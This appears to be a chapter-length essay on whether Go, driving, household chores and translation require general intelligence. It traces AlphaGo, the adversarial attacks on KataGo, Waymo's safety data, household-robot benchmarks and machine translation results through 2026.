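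In 2016 Johnson wrote that his remark about "the real thing" no longer seemed so true. His change of mind was fair as far as it relied on Mitchell's points about what AlphaGo could not do. He also argued that the glory belonged to the people who built the program, and that Lee had been "playing against an army". That is true, but it would be equally true of a machine that could do everything a person can.

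### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human examples. Given only the rules, the program started with random play and learned entirely from games against itself. DeepMind also dropped the rollouts and merged the policy and value networks into one network with two outputs.

The new method trained the network to match the results of the program's search. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 30%, but the program then spends 30% of its search tries on A and 65% on B. Because the search looks ahead, its percentages are usually better than the network's first guess, so training shifts the network's probabilities towards them. The next search then starts from a better guess. The value output is also trained to predict each game's winner.

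After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The Future of Life Institute's *DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero Becomes Go Champion Without Human Assistance* (2017) quotes Hassabis emphasizing that the program used less computing power and no human data. He hoped to apply such breakthroughs to problems like protein folding and the design of new materials, a cautious claim that the progress would transfer beyond Go.

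AlphaZero, which followed two months later, applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It beat the leading chess and shogi programs, and also the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. This partly answers Mitchell's complaint about similar games with different rules. The training method was fairly general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Each program was as narrow as Deep Blue, and the one that had learned Go could not play chess.

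The method also had limits. AlphaZero needed the exact rules, so that it could simulate the result of any move, and an undisputed winner at the end of each game. A later program, MuZero, learned without being taught the rules. Games with hidden information, such as poker, required a different technique. The program that beat professional poker players used counterfactual regret minimization, which repeatedly adjusts a strategy according to how much better the alternatives would have done. So the transfer claim held for board games in which both players see everything, and became weaker the less a task resembled those games.

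### The attack on KataGo

David Wu released KataGo, a free Go program, in 2019. It learns much as AlphaZero does but needs far less computation to train, and by 2022 it was the strongest Go program available to the public. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) investigated whether KataGo had weaknesses that an opponent could reliably exploit.

They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. In ordinary self-play, both sides improve together. Here KataGo stayed fixed, and the adversary learned only from its own moves in their games. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, and did so during its search to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the numbers inside the network. It began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

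The first adversary won by something close to a technicality in the scoring rules for computer Go. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, which a human opponent would have regarded as KataGo's territory. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the scattered stones prevented KataGo from counting that territory. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

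They repeated the training against the repaired KataGo, and the new adversary found a much more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo fails to save it. For most of the game, KataGo's value network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring.

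More search helped KataGo against the adversary, but not enough to be a practical defense. Wang and colleagues measured search in visits, the number of tries per move in the tree search. At 4,096 visits, where they estimated KataGo to be much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which would take a good home computer more than an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

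The adversary was a terrible Go player. It lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo would have crushed.

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its method himself, without a computer's help during play. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the ring to beat several other leading programs.

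### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way, so that it would learn to defend against it. The original adversary then rarely won, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was Wu's, which by then had run for much longer and included more positions. The second was nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third used a different type of network.

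KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small overlapping patches of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to evaluate whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached about the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals.

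New adversaries beat all three defenses with some form of ring:

| Defense | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 network | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
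| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates are not strictly comparable, since the adversaries had different amounts of training, but none of the defenses made KataGo safe. People would see the rings as minor variations on one trick. KataGo's networks learned to handle the versions they had trained on, but failed when the ring was longer or had a smaller group inside it.

The defenses did make attacks require more computing, a point also made in *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the same experiments. One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained against the winner of the arms race won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. They also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so faster ways to generate attacks might eventually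 give KataGo enough variety to learn from.

Since the transformer failed as well, convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays itself faces an opponent with the same misjudgment, which will not deliberately build up a ring to capture it. The error therefore loses few games in training, which does little to correct it.

They also found an attack without a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then cannot capture one in return because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. A reader who commented on *Beyond the Board* thought that this attack and some others exploit limited foresight by delaying the damage until it is too far ahead for the network to notice. This fits the attacks that weaken as KataGo searches more, but it does not explain the original ring attack well, because that attack still worked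 at 10 million visits.

### How strong KataGo is in ordinary games

KataGo's strength was nonetheless real. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, a victory he discussed in The Dong-Ilbo's *Shin Jin-seo rallies to beat KataGo*. But he started each game with a two-stone advantage and had more time to think. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, and the conditions were meant to give both sides roughly equal chances.

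Shin, the best player alive, seems to have won by playing ordinary Go very well, and he needed two extra stones to have an even chance. Pelrine, an amateur who knew about the ring, could give KataGo nine extra stones and still win. Both results are possible because KataGo is far better than any person in positions that arise when both sides try to play well. The ring almost never arises unless a player sets it up, and in those positions KataGo is worse than a beginner who has heard of the trick.

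This also makes the wording of a claim about Go matter. Hut spoke of a computer that "beats humans at Go", and Johnson of defeating a champion. AlphaGo did both. A claim that only a general intelligence could beat *anyone* at Go, like Hofstadter's about chess, would be harder to judge, because an amateur with the right instructions can beat KataGo. It would still be a little perverse to call that claim unrefuted, since KataGo loses these games because it misjudges rings, not because it lacks a more general ability such as discussing poetry.

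### Whether people have similar blind spots

The obvious objection is that people can be fooled too, for example by magicians. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Veerabadran and colleagues in which, according to its title, subtle image manipulations influence human as well as machine perception.

The experiments were also unequal, because the adversary trained for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a single graphics processor against an opponent that could not learn from its defeats. Human Go champions do learn from theirs, so nobody has been able to search them for weaknesses in the same way. Such a search might find a few that are equally embarrassing. People had played and studied KataGo for years, but it took a computer search to find a reliable way to exploit the ring.

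Tseng and colleagues also favor people in one of their tests of robustness, which requires a program to avoid losing blunders that a human would not make. Human players pass this test automatically. If the test instead required players to avoid blunders that KataGo would not make, every professional would fail it in nearly every game.

These are good reasons not to treat the ring as proof that KataGo has no real skill, or that people have no such gaps. But people and KataGo recover differently. A novice who hears about the ring once can watch for it from then on, whatever its shape and whatever lies inside. KataGo's networks trained on large numbers of examples and still did not learn the general idea. Some human errors are just as stubborn, such as optical illusions that persist after someone has measured the lines. Even then, a person who knows about the illusion can rely on a ruler instead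 of their eyes, whereas KataGo has no comparable way to override its own evaluation of a ring.

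## Driving and household work, 2004 to 2026

By the 1980s some researchers suspected that everyday physical skills, such as driving a car or cleaning a kitchen, would be harder for machines than board games. Most adults can do both of these tasks, but neither has the exact rules or undisputed winner of chess and Go.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. People now call this observation Moravec's paradox.

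Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has refined seeing and moving in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort or awareness. He thought that abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". On this view, reasoning feels hard because people are not very good at it, so a machine does not need to be very good at it to match them.

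If Moravec was right, engineers should find a skill harder to reproduce the longer it has been evolving. Some examples fit this well. Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at marking each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

Other examples, such as vision, fit the paradox badly. Vision is among the oldest skills, and people cited it as a standard case of the paradox until about 2012, when neural networks suddenly became much better at recognizing objects. Arvind Narayanan (2026) notes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind those networks in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but that progress stalled until people started using graphics processors for AI. The delay had more to do with hardware than with how long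 ago vision evolved.

The order in which robots have learned physical skills also conflicts with Moravec's claim that older evolved skills are harder to automate. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the abilities of robots for the research institute Epoch AI and found navigation far ahead of handling objects. Yet animals navigated around obstacles long before any had hands, and folding shirts is a much more recent skill. Rivière and Denain's explanation, which does not mention evolution, is that a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimeters off course without harm, but a robot reaching for a glass cannot. They add that navigation involves no contact forces and that what a robot learns about it in simulation carries over better to the real world.

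Driving and folding a shirt both rely on skills that evolved long ago, such as judging how fast something is approaching for driving, and touch and grip for folding. A defender of Moravec could point to the age of touch and grip, but that wouldn't distinguish folding from driving. Moravec's explanation can be used to predict how robots will do on a new task only after someone has decided which old skills the task consists of, and people may be tempted to decide this after seeing how the robots did.

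Narayanan's more basic objection is that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Thousands of tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe, are easy for both people and computers, but researchers ignore them because they are boring. Many others, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, are hard for both, and researchers mostly avoid them because they make no progress on them. If you leave out both groups, the remaining tasks will inevitably seem harder for computers the easier they are for people.

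He also argues that reasoning was never as easy for computers as Moravec thought. Programs of the 1970s reasoned well about stacking blocks, where the rules were complete, but failed in open-ended situations. This seems right, and it makes the paradox less useful for forecasting which task machines will master next. Still, how hard a task feels to people can be a very poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

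### The left turn

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane expected computers to do well at work that people could write down as rules. They gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of work that people could not write down this way. The driver has to watch the oncoming cars, the signal and anyone crossing the road while listening for sirens. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce what the driver does.

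They did not claim that the turn needs general intelligence, and they gave no date. Their argument and the forecast that humans would stay ahead of computers at Go until 2035 both relied on the assumption that people would have to spell out the expert's knowledge.

The same year, the US military research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, with a prize of $1 million. The route was about 140 miles long, and the best vehicle got stuck after a little more than seven. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert route, and a Stanford car called Stanley won in just under seven hours. DARPA added traffic in 2007, when the vehicles had to cover about 60 miles of streets on a disused air base among other robots and cars with human drivers. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's car, Boss, won. To qualify, the vehicles had to pass a test that included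 left turns across oncoming traffic.

A program can handle part of the left turn with arithmetic. Suppose the turn takes 5 seconds. An oncoming car that is 60 meters away and traveling at 15 meters per second (about 34 miles per hour) will arrive in 4 seconds, so the program waits. If the car is 120 meters away, it will arrive in 8 seconds, so the program can turn with 3 seconds to spare. Boss's programmers wrote much of its behavior at intersections as rules of this general kind. Levy and Murnane had doubted that this method would work, but it did within three years.

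But it worked on a closed course without pedestrians or cyclists, which removed much of the difficulty in their example. The rules also required accurate positions and speeds for every nearby vehicle, and getting those from sensors was a large part of the problem. Google started a driverless car project in 2009 and hired engineers from the DARPA teams. The project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020.

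Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, came closer to claiming that driving needs general intelligence. In July 2021 he wrote on Twitter that generalized self-driving was a hard problem because it required solving a large part of real-world AI. He did not say it required solving all of it. In April 2019 he had forecast that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. That forecast was wrong. Early in 2026 Tesla still had no approval to offer autonomous passenger service in California, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field.

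### How a driverless taxi works

A typical driverless taxi divides the work into stages, which it repeats many times a second:

1. **Sensing.** Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings. Neural networks turn their signals into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 20 meters ahead moving at 5 meters per second.
2. **Locating the car.** The software matches what the sensors pick up against a detailed map that the company made beforehand. The map already contains the lanes, stop lines and traffic lights, so the software only has to detect what has changed or is moving.
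3. **Prediction.** Another set of networks estimates what each road user might do next. For an oncoming car, it might give a probability of 90% to driving straight on and 10% to slowing down for a turn.
4. **Planning.** The software compares possible paths for the next several seconds, rejects those that risk a collision or break traffic law, and picks one that makes progress without jolting the passengers. The car then steers and brakes to follow it.

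In a left turn, prediction covers what the arithmetic above left out, such as whether the pedestrian on the corner is about to step off the curb. Nobody has to write rules for this, because the networks learn it from recordings of real traffic, much as AlphaGo's policy network learned from expert moves.

The stages are becoming less distinct. Stanford HAI describes a shift towards systems that combine reasoning and action in one model, such as Alpamayo 1, which produces a path for the car from images and language.

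Two further arrangements make the task easier than it is for a human driver. First, the company chooses which streets the cars may use and can suspend service when conditions are bad. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a summary of the same survey, notes that companies have mostly deployed driverless cars in places with favorable weather. Second, when the software cannot work out what to do, for example at an unusual road closure, the car can contact a remote employee. Waymo says these employees answer questions or suggest a route while the car still does the driving.

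### Rides and crashes in 2026

By late 2025 Waymo had about 2,500 driverless taxis and was giving around 450,000 rides a week in the United States. Stanford HAI estimates that Baidu's Apollo Go gave about 11 million driverless rides in China during 2025. In September 2026 Waymo began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, for a total of 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

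The most detailed recent figures come from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service there. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyzed its data for July to September 2026:

| Measure | Waymo in California, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rides | 4.08 million (1,528,823 of them in September) |
| Miles driven | 33.3 million |
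| Share of miles without a rider | 47.9% |
| Remote-assistance stops | 161,824, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles |
| Collisions | 201, or 6.0 per million miles |

September's total was 50% higher than a year earlier, though growth was not entirely smooth. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months and returned to them only at the end of July. The collision rate was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the commission has published comparable data.

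The collision rate can't be compared directly with that of human drivers, because the commission counts any contact, however minor, while human drivers rarely report a scraped bumper. Waymo compares its more serious crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Up to September 2025, it counted 8 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an estimated 198 for human drivers. This category presumably includes most crashes during left turns.

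Stanford HAI reprints these figures but warns that they come from the company. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a similar comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles, and also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Peer review makes the method more trustworthy, but the study is still not independent. Even so, the difference is almost 25 to 1, so even if the benchmark has a large error, it seems very likely that Waymo's cars handle intersections more safely than the average driver on the same streets.

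### Level 4, level 5 and LeCun's complaint

On November 22, 2026, after reports that an AI model had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that this was a strange kind of superintelligence if "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving". He added that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of training data. NDTV (2026) also quoted one person who objected that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying customers, and that it was irrelevant what anyone called level 5.

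The levels come from SAE International, an association of engineers, which ranks driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 4, the system does all the driving within stated limits, such as certain streets or certain weather, and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. At level 5, it does the same wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. A level 5 car therefore need not drive through a flood or a whiteout, but it must be able to drive on a muddy farm track or in a city that its makers have never mapped.

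LeCun and his critic were both right about the facts. Waymo's taxis are level 4, and no company has a level 5 car. The two disagreed about which level counts as being able to drive, and either choice is reasonable. Level 4 is enough for most passengers, who want to get across town, but replacing every driver would require something close to level 5.

The claim that driving needs general intelligence must therefore be judged separately for each level. Waymo's system refutes it for level 4. The system can do nothing useful except drive, and it was already carrying the public without a driver in 2020, before models that combine vision and language became common in driving research.

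Waymo's software can complete ordinary trips alone, which is enough to refute the claim that such trips require general intelligence. In California, there were only about 4 remote-assistance stops for every 100 rides, so even if each stop affected a different ride, about 96 rides had none. One could still object that the cars rely on remote employees, who have general intelligence. This objection is stronger than the similar one about Deep Blue's engineers, who did their work before the machine chose its moves, because Waymo's employees help during the ride. A taxi service with nobody on call would be a harder task, and no evidence shows that Waymo could run one.

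Level 5 driving has not been achieved, so whether it requires general intelligence remains open. Narrow systems might get there gradually, as companies add cities and roads until few limits remain. Waymo's expansion to 14 cities gives this view some support. The opposing view is that the remaining situations are rare and varied, such as a police officer waving cars across a lawn, and require a general understanding of what is going on. A level 4 service can avoid many of these situations by staying out of an area or asking for help, so its success is weak evidence that narrow systems can handle them. Waymo's cars still needed remote assistance about once every 200 miles, although some of those stops may have been for simple confirmations.

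LeCun argued that a superintelligence should be able to drive, and that today's AI therefore isn't one. Unlike Musk's argument in 2021, this doesn't imply that only a general intelligence could drive. Driverless taxis don't refute LeCun's argument, because the system that drives them is not the one that helped with the proof. Even if a narrow program reached level 5, the mathematical model would be no better at driving.

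LeCun's comparison with 17-year-olds is about how quickly someone learns, which is a separate matter. One person replied that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training. By then she can see well, knows that children chase balls into the road, and has spent years as a passenger. This makes learning to drive in 20 hours less impressive, but it also supports part of LeCun's point, since she can apply what she learned elsewhere to driving. A driverless system has to learn most of that from driving data.

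### The 12% figure for household robots

In the same post LeCun said that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. A widely repeated statistic seems to support him. Stanford HAI wrote in its 2026 summary that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks", and its *Inside the AI Index* (2026) gave folding clothes and washing dishes as examples.

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge was a competition in household chores, held entirely in simulation. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, completed 12.4% of its attempts on the held-out test. The competition used 50 tasks from a set of 1,000 simulated activities, which the designers built after surveying people about which chores they would like robots to do.

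Stanford HAI compared this figure with 89.4% on RLBench, another test of robot skills, to illustrate the gap between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes. But RLBench is also a simulation, and the more important difference is probably that its tasks are much shorter.

The BEHAVIOR tasks require a robot to move between rooms, use both arms and complete many steps in the right order. The competition gave each team 200 demonstrations per task, averaging about six and a half minutes each, recorded by people controlling the simulated robot. Entrants also received a Q-score, which gave partial credit for the share of a task's goals that the robot achieved. The winner's Q-score was 26%, about twice its rate of complete success.

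One would expect that gap if errors accumulate. Suppose a chore has ten steps, and the robot must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 81% of the time, it will finish the chore in about 12% of attempts. At 92% per step, it would finish about 43%. Real steps vary in difficulty and are not independent, but the calculation shows how a moderate improvement in basic skills can have a large effect on the final score.

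The winners' analysis suggests that no single missing ability explains the failures. In *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), Larchenko and colleagues reported that the robot had almost solved some tasks, failing only from awkward starting positions. The tasks it never completed usually contained either one very precise step, at which even the human operators often failed, or a sequence slightly too long for the model to follow. Longer tasks were harder mainly because they had more steps.

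### The 2026 results

The 2026 competition had 100 tasks, seven simulated houses instead of three, and stricter time limits, but scores still rose sharply. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-placed team's system. The team started with Cosmos 3, a model trained on text, images, video, sound and actions, and taught it to predict what the robot's cameras would show next and which movements to make. The system also estimated how far through the task the robot was, since a half-clean kitchen can look much the same at different points.

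Three other groups reported results they had measured themselves. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model watches for failures and sends corrections to the model that moves the robot. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), the team that came ninth describes using a single model for nearly all the tasks. He and colleagues also cite a group that gave GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, notes based on the human demonstrations and used it to control the robot.

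| System | Tasks | Complete success | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, 2025 winner | 50 | 12.4% | Held-out |
| He and colleagues, second in 2026 | 100 | 41.2% | Official private test |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* | 100 | 45.4% | Own test on public cases |
| GPT-6 Astra with prepared notes | 100 | 37% | Own test, one attempt per task |
| *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, ninth in 2026 | 100 | 27.3% | Own test on public cases |

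The 12% figure was therefore out of date within a year, even as a measure of simulated housework. Easier tasks among the 50 new ones could explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it. On the 50 old tasks, the ninth-placed team's model had a Q-score of 0.371, compared with 0.260 the year before, although it had 25% less time.

The abilities of physical robots are harder to summarize, because companies choose what to show. Rivière and Denain rated laundry folding and tidying a bedroom as the household tasks closest to practical use. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. DYNA Robotics' robots had folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months. But no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen after a meal, and only specialized kitchen machines had cooked pasta or made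 a salad. Few companies had shown that their robots could handle unfamiliar objects or homes.

Later results on physical robots are better but still modest. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports an average success rate of 58% on 12 tasks for the new action model, against 27% for an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. The robot stayed at a table, and most of the tasks were short, such as putting things away.

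Shapiro thought that robots needed general intelligence because they must cope with new circumstances. This is already wrong for single chores, since a narrow machine can fold towels all day well enough for customers to pay for it. It has not yet been disproved for housework as a whole, meaning whatever needs doing in an unfamiliar home.

It is also unclear what kind of system will do it first. On 14 tasks that the ninth-placed team's robot model found especially hard, GPT-6 Astra had a Q-score of 0.639 and the robot model 0.108. This suggests that broad knowledge helps with some chores, though the team chose the tasks because its own model did badly on them. But according to He and colleagues, the system that used GPT-6 Astra for all 100 tasks needed more than 400 minutes per task, including preparation, for chores that took human operators about six minutes on average.

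Even the more specialized systems are less narrow than Deep Blue was. He and colleagues left the part of Cosmos 3 that handles language and visual reasoning unchanged, so their robot controller presumably kept abilities unrelated to housework. If a system like this learned to run a household, it would count as a broad system meeting the claim.

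## Translation, pronouns and conversation, 1960 to 2026

People can talk and write about anything, so a machine that understands language may need to know something about everything. This was the main argument that language required general intelligence, and it was stronger than any given for chess. Researchers applied it in particular to translating a text, working out what a pronoun refers to, and holding a conversation.

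### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist, was one of the first people to work full time on machine translation. *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954) listed what a good translator of a novel needs, including imagination and some knowledge of the author's life. He later thought that a machine would fail to translate even a very simple story. His example, in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), was about a boy named John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen."

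"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for a small child, and most languages have different words for the two. A reader chooses the playpen at once because she knows that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make this choice, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

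Warren Weaver, a mathematician whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, had suggested that a program could always work out what a word means from enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this was true only for intelligent readers. The story about John contains nothing about size, so the program could read all of it and still lack the relevant fact. Nearby words can also mislead. A program that treats "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" means a writing pen will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

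Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that somebody could give the machine the facts it lacked. He said that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and called the idea "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, in a sense. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Nobody stores all these facts, because people can infer them when needed. Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

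Bar-Hillel also warned that progress on translation would look better than it was. Suppose a program settles the meaning of 16 words in a 20-word Russian sentence and leaves three possible translations for each of the other four. Only 3^4 = 81 versions remain of the original tens of thousands, so the work seems nearly finished. He expected the remaining cases to take many times the effort of the earlier ones, and a few percent never to be solved.

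Bar-Hillel said that translation needs encyclopedic knowledge and the ability to draw inferences from it, though he did not say that it needs general intelligence. He predicted that machines would have neither ability nor knowledge of this kind in the foreseeable future. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) dropped the time limit and wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. Oettinger (1963), another early researcher on machine translation, broadly agreed with his critique. Bar-Hillel thought that people should instead build machines to help human translators, who would correct the output.

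### Statistical and neural translation

Bar-Hillel's longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), included a section on why researchers overestimated statistics. But statistical methods eventually produced the first translation programs that could handle almost any text. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM took the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French and had a computer count which English and French words tended to appear in corresponding sentences.

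To translate an English sentence *e*, a program of this kind looks for the French sentence *f* with the highest value of

P(f) × P(e | f).

P(f) is the probability of *f* as a piece of French, which the program estimates from how often short sequences of words occur in French texts. P(e | f) is the probability that someone would translate *f* as *e*, which it estimates from the paired sentences.

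Such a program can pass Bar-Hillel's test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the French word *stylo* (a writing pen) corresponds to "pen" 80% of the time, and *parc* (a playpen, but more often a park) only 1% of the time. Suppose also that *dans le parc* is 200 times as common in French as *dans le stylo*. Then *parc* scores 0.01 × 200 = 2 and *stylo* scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the program correctly chooses *parc* for "The box was in the pen." But if it considers only three words at a time, it will make the same comparison for "The ink was in the pen" and wrongly choose *parc* again. Bar-Hillel had predicted that this sort of trick would fail on the next example.

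Google Translate used statistical methods until 2016, when Google began replacing them with neural networks. These take in a whole sentence and produce the translation one word at a time, so "ink" can affect whether "pen" becomes *stylo* or *parc*, however far apart the two English words are. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network that calculates, for each new word, how much weight to give every word before it. They tested it mainly on translation, and it later became the basis of large language models.

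### Hofstadter's criticism and change of mind

In January 2018 Douglas Hofstadter, whose prediction about chess had failed two decades earlier, published *The Shallowness of Google Translate* in The Atlantic. It opens with a friend of his and a Danish woman who wrote to each other through Google Translate even though each spoke the other's language well. Hofstadter then tries to show how little the program understood.

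One of Hofstadter's test sentences was about a couple who have two of everything, including "his car and her car". *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) explains that the French words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, not the owner. Both cars are *sa voiture*, so a word-for-word translation loses the contrast that is the point of the sentence. Google Translate made this mistake. A person would notice the problem and add something to show who owns which car.

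Hofstadter thought that translators need ideas as well as facts. Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation* quotes his description of reading a text until it brings to mind a "halo" of related situations, and only then looking for a natural way to express them in the other language. On this view, a program that never forms the ideas would always make mistakes like the one about the cars.

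*Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), a blog post that argues Hofstadter's essay goes badly wrong in a few places, agrees that Google Translate did not usually match even good human translators. It disagrees with him mostly about what the failures implied for the future.

By June 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind about that. In an interview that month, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed translation, chess and Go among the seemingly unreachable goals that had "started toppling". He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind, and he called the collapse of this belief traumatic.

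After Deep Blue's first win, Hofstadter concluded that chess required less thought than he had believed. In 2023 he concluded that the human mind itself might be less complex than he had thought. The different conclusion seems reasonable, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas GPT-4 could translate, answer hard questions and write poetry. But he said GPT-4 made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, and The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him warning against treating systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities on the world.

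### Translation in 2025 and 2026

The best public evidence on translation comes from WMT, an annual conference that runs a contest on newly collected texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported on 60 systems, whose output professional annotators checked for errors. The organizers deliberately chose difficult news articles, social media posts and speech. They also had people translate the same texts and mixed these translations in with the systems' output.

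The human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. The ratings could not reliably separate the members of that group. The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google. The same contest's report a year earlier was subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet".

This is strong evidence against Bar-Hillel's "never", but it does not show that machines can translate anything as well as a person. The human translators were competent professionals, not the best in their field. Literary texts were the easiest, but the English one was an amateur story from a fan-fiction website, so the result is weak evidence about the novels Bar-Hillel had in mind in 1954. Systems still had trouble with specialized terms, unusual spelling and grammatical gender, which caused Hofstadter's problem with the cars.

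Many of the newest entries are general language models given suitable instructions. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the University of Amsterdam. A language model translates a passage and then repeatedly tries to improve the translation. Language models then compare the versions in pairs, and the version that wins the most comparisons is submitted.

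There are also models that specialize in translation. The Chinese company Tencent compared its own with general models in *Hy-MT3* (2026), using two scoring methods. In both, language models rate the translations from 0 to 100:

| System | Kind | Tencent's score | GEMBA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning first | General | 94.1 | 82.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, reasoning first | General | 92.1 | 83.0 |
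| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning first | General | 91.8 | 83.3 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion parameters | Translation | 88.5 | 81.9 |
| Hy-MT3, 1.8 billion parameters | Translation | 75.1 | 71.7 |
| Microsoft Translator | Translation | 71.1 | 69.9 |

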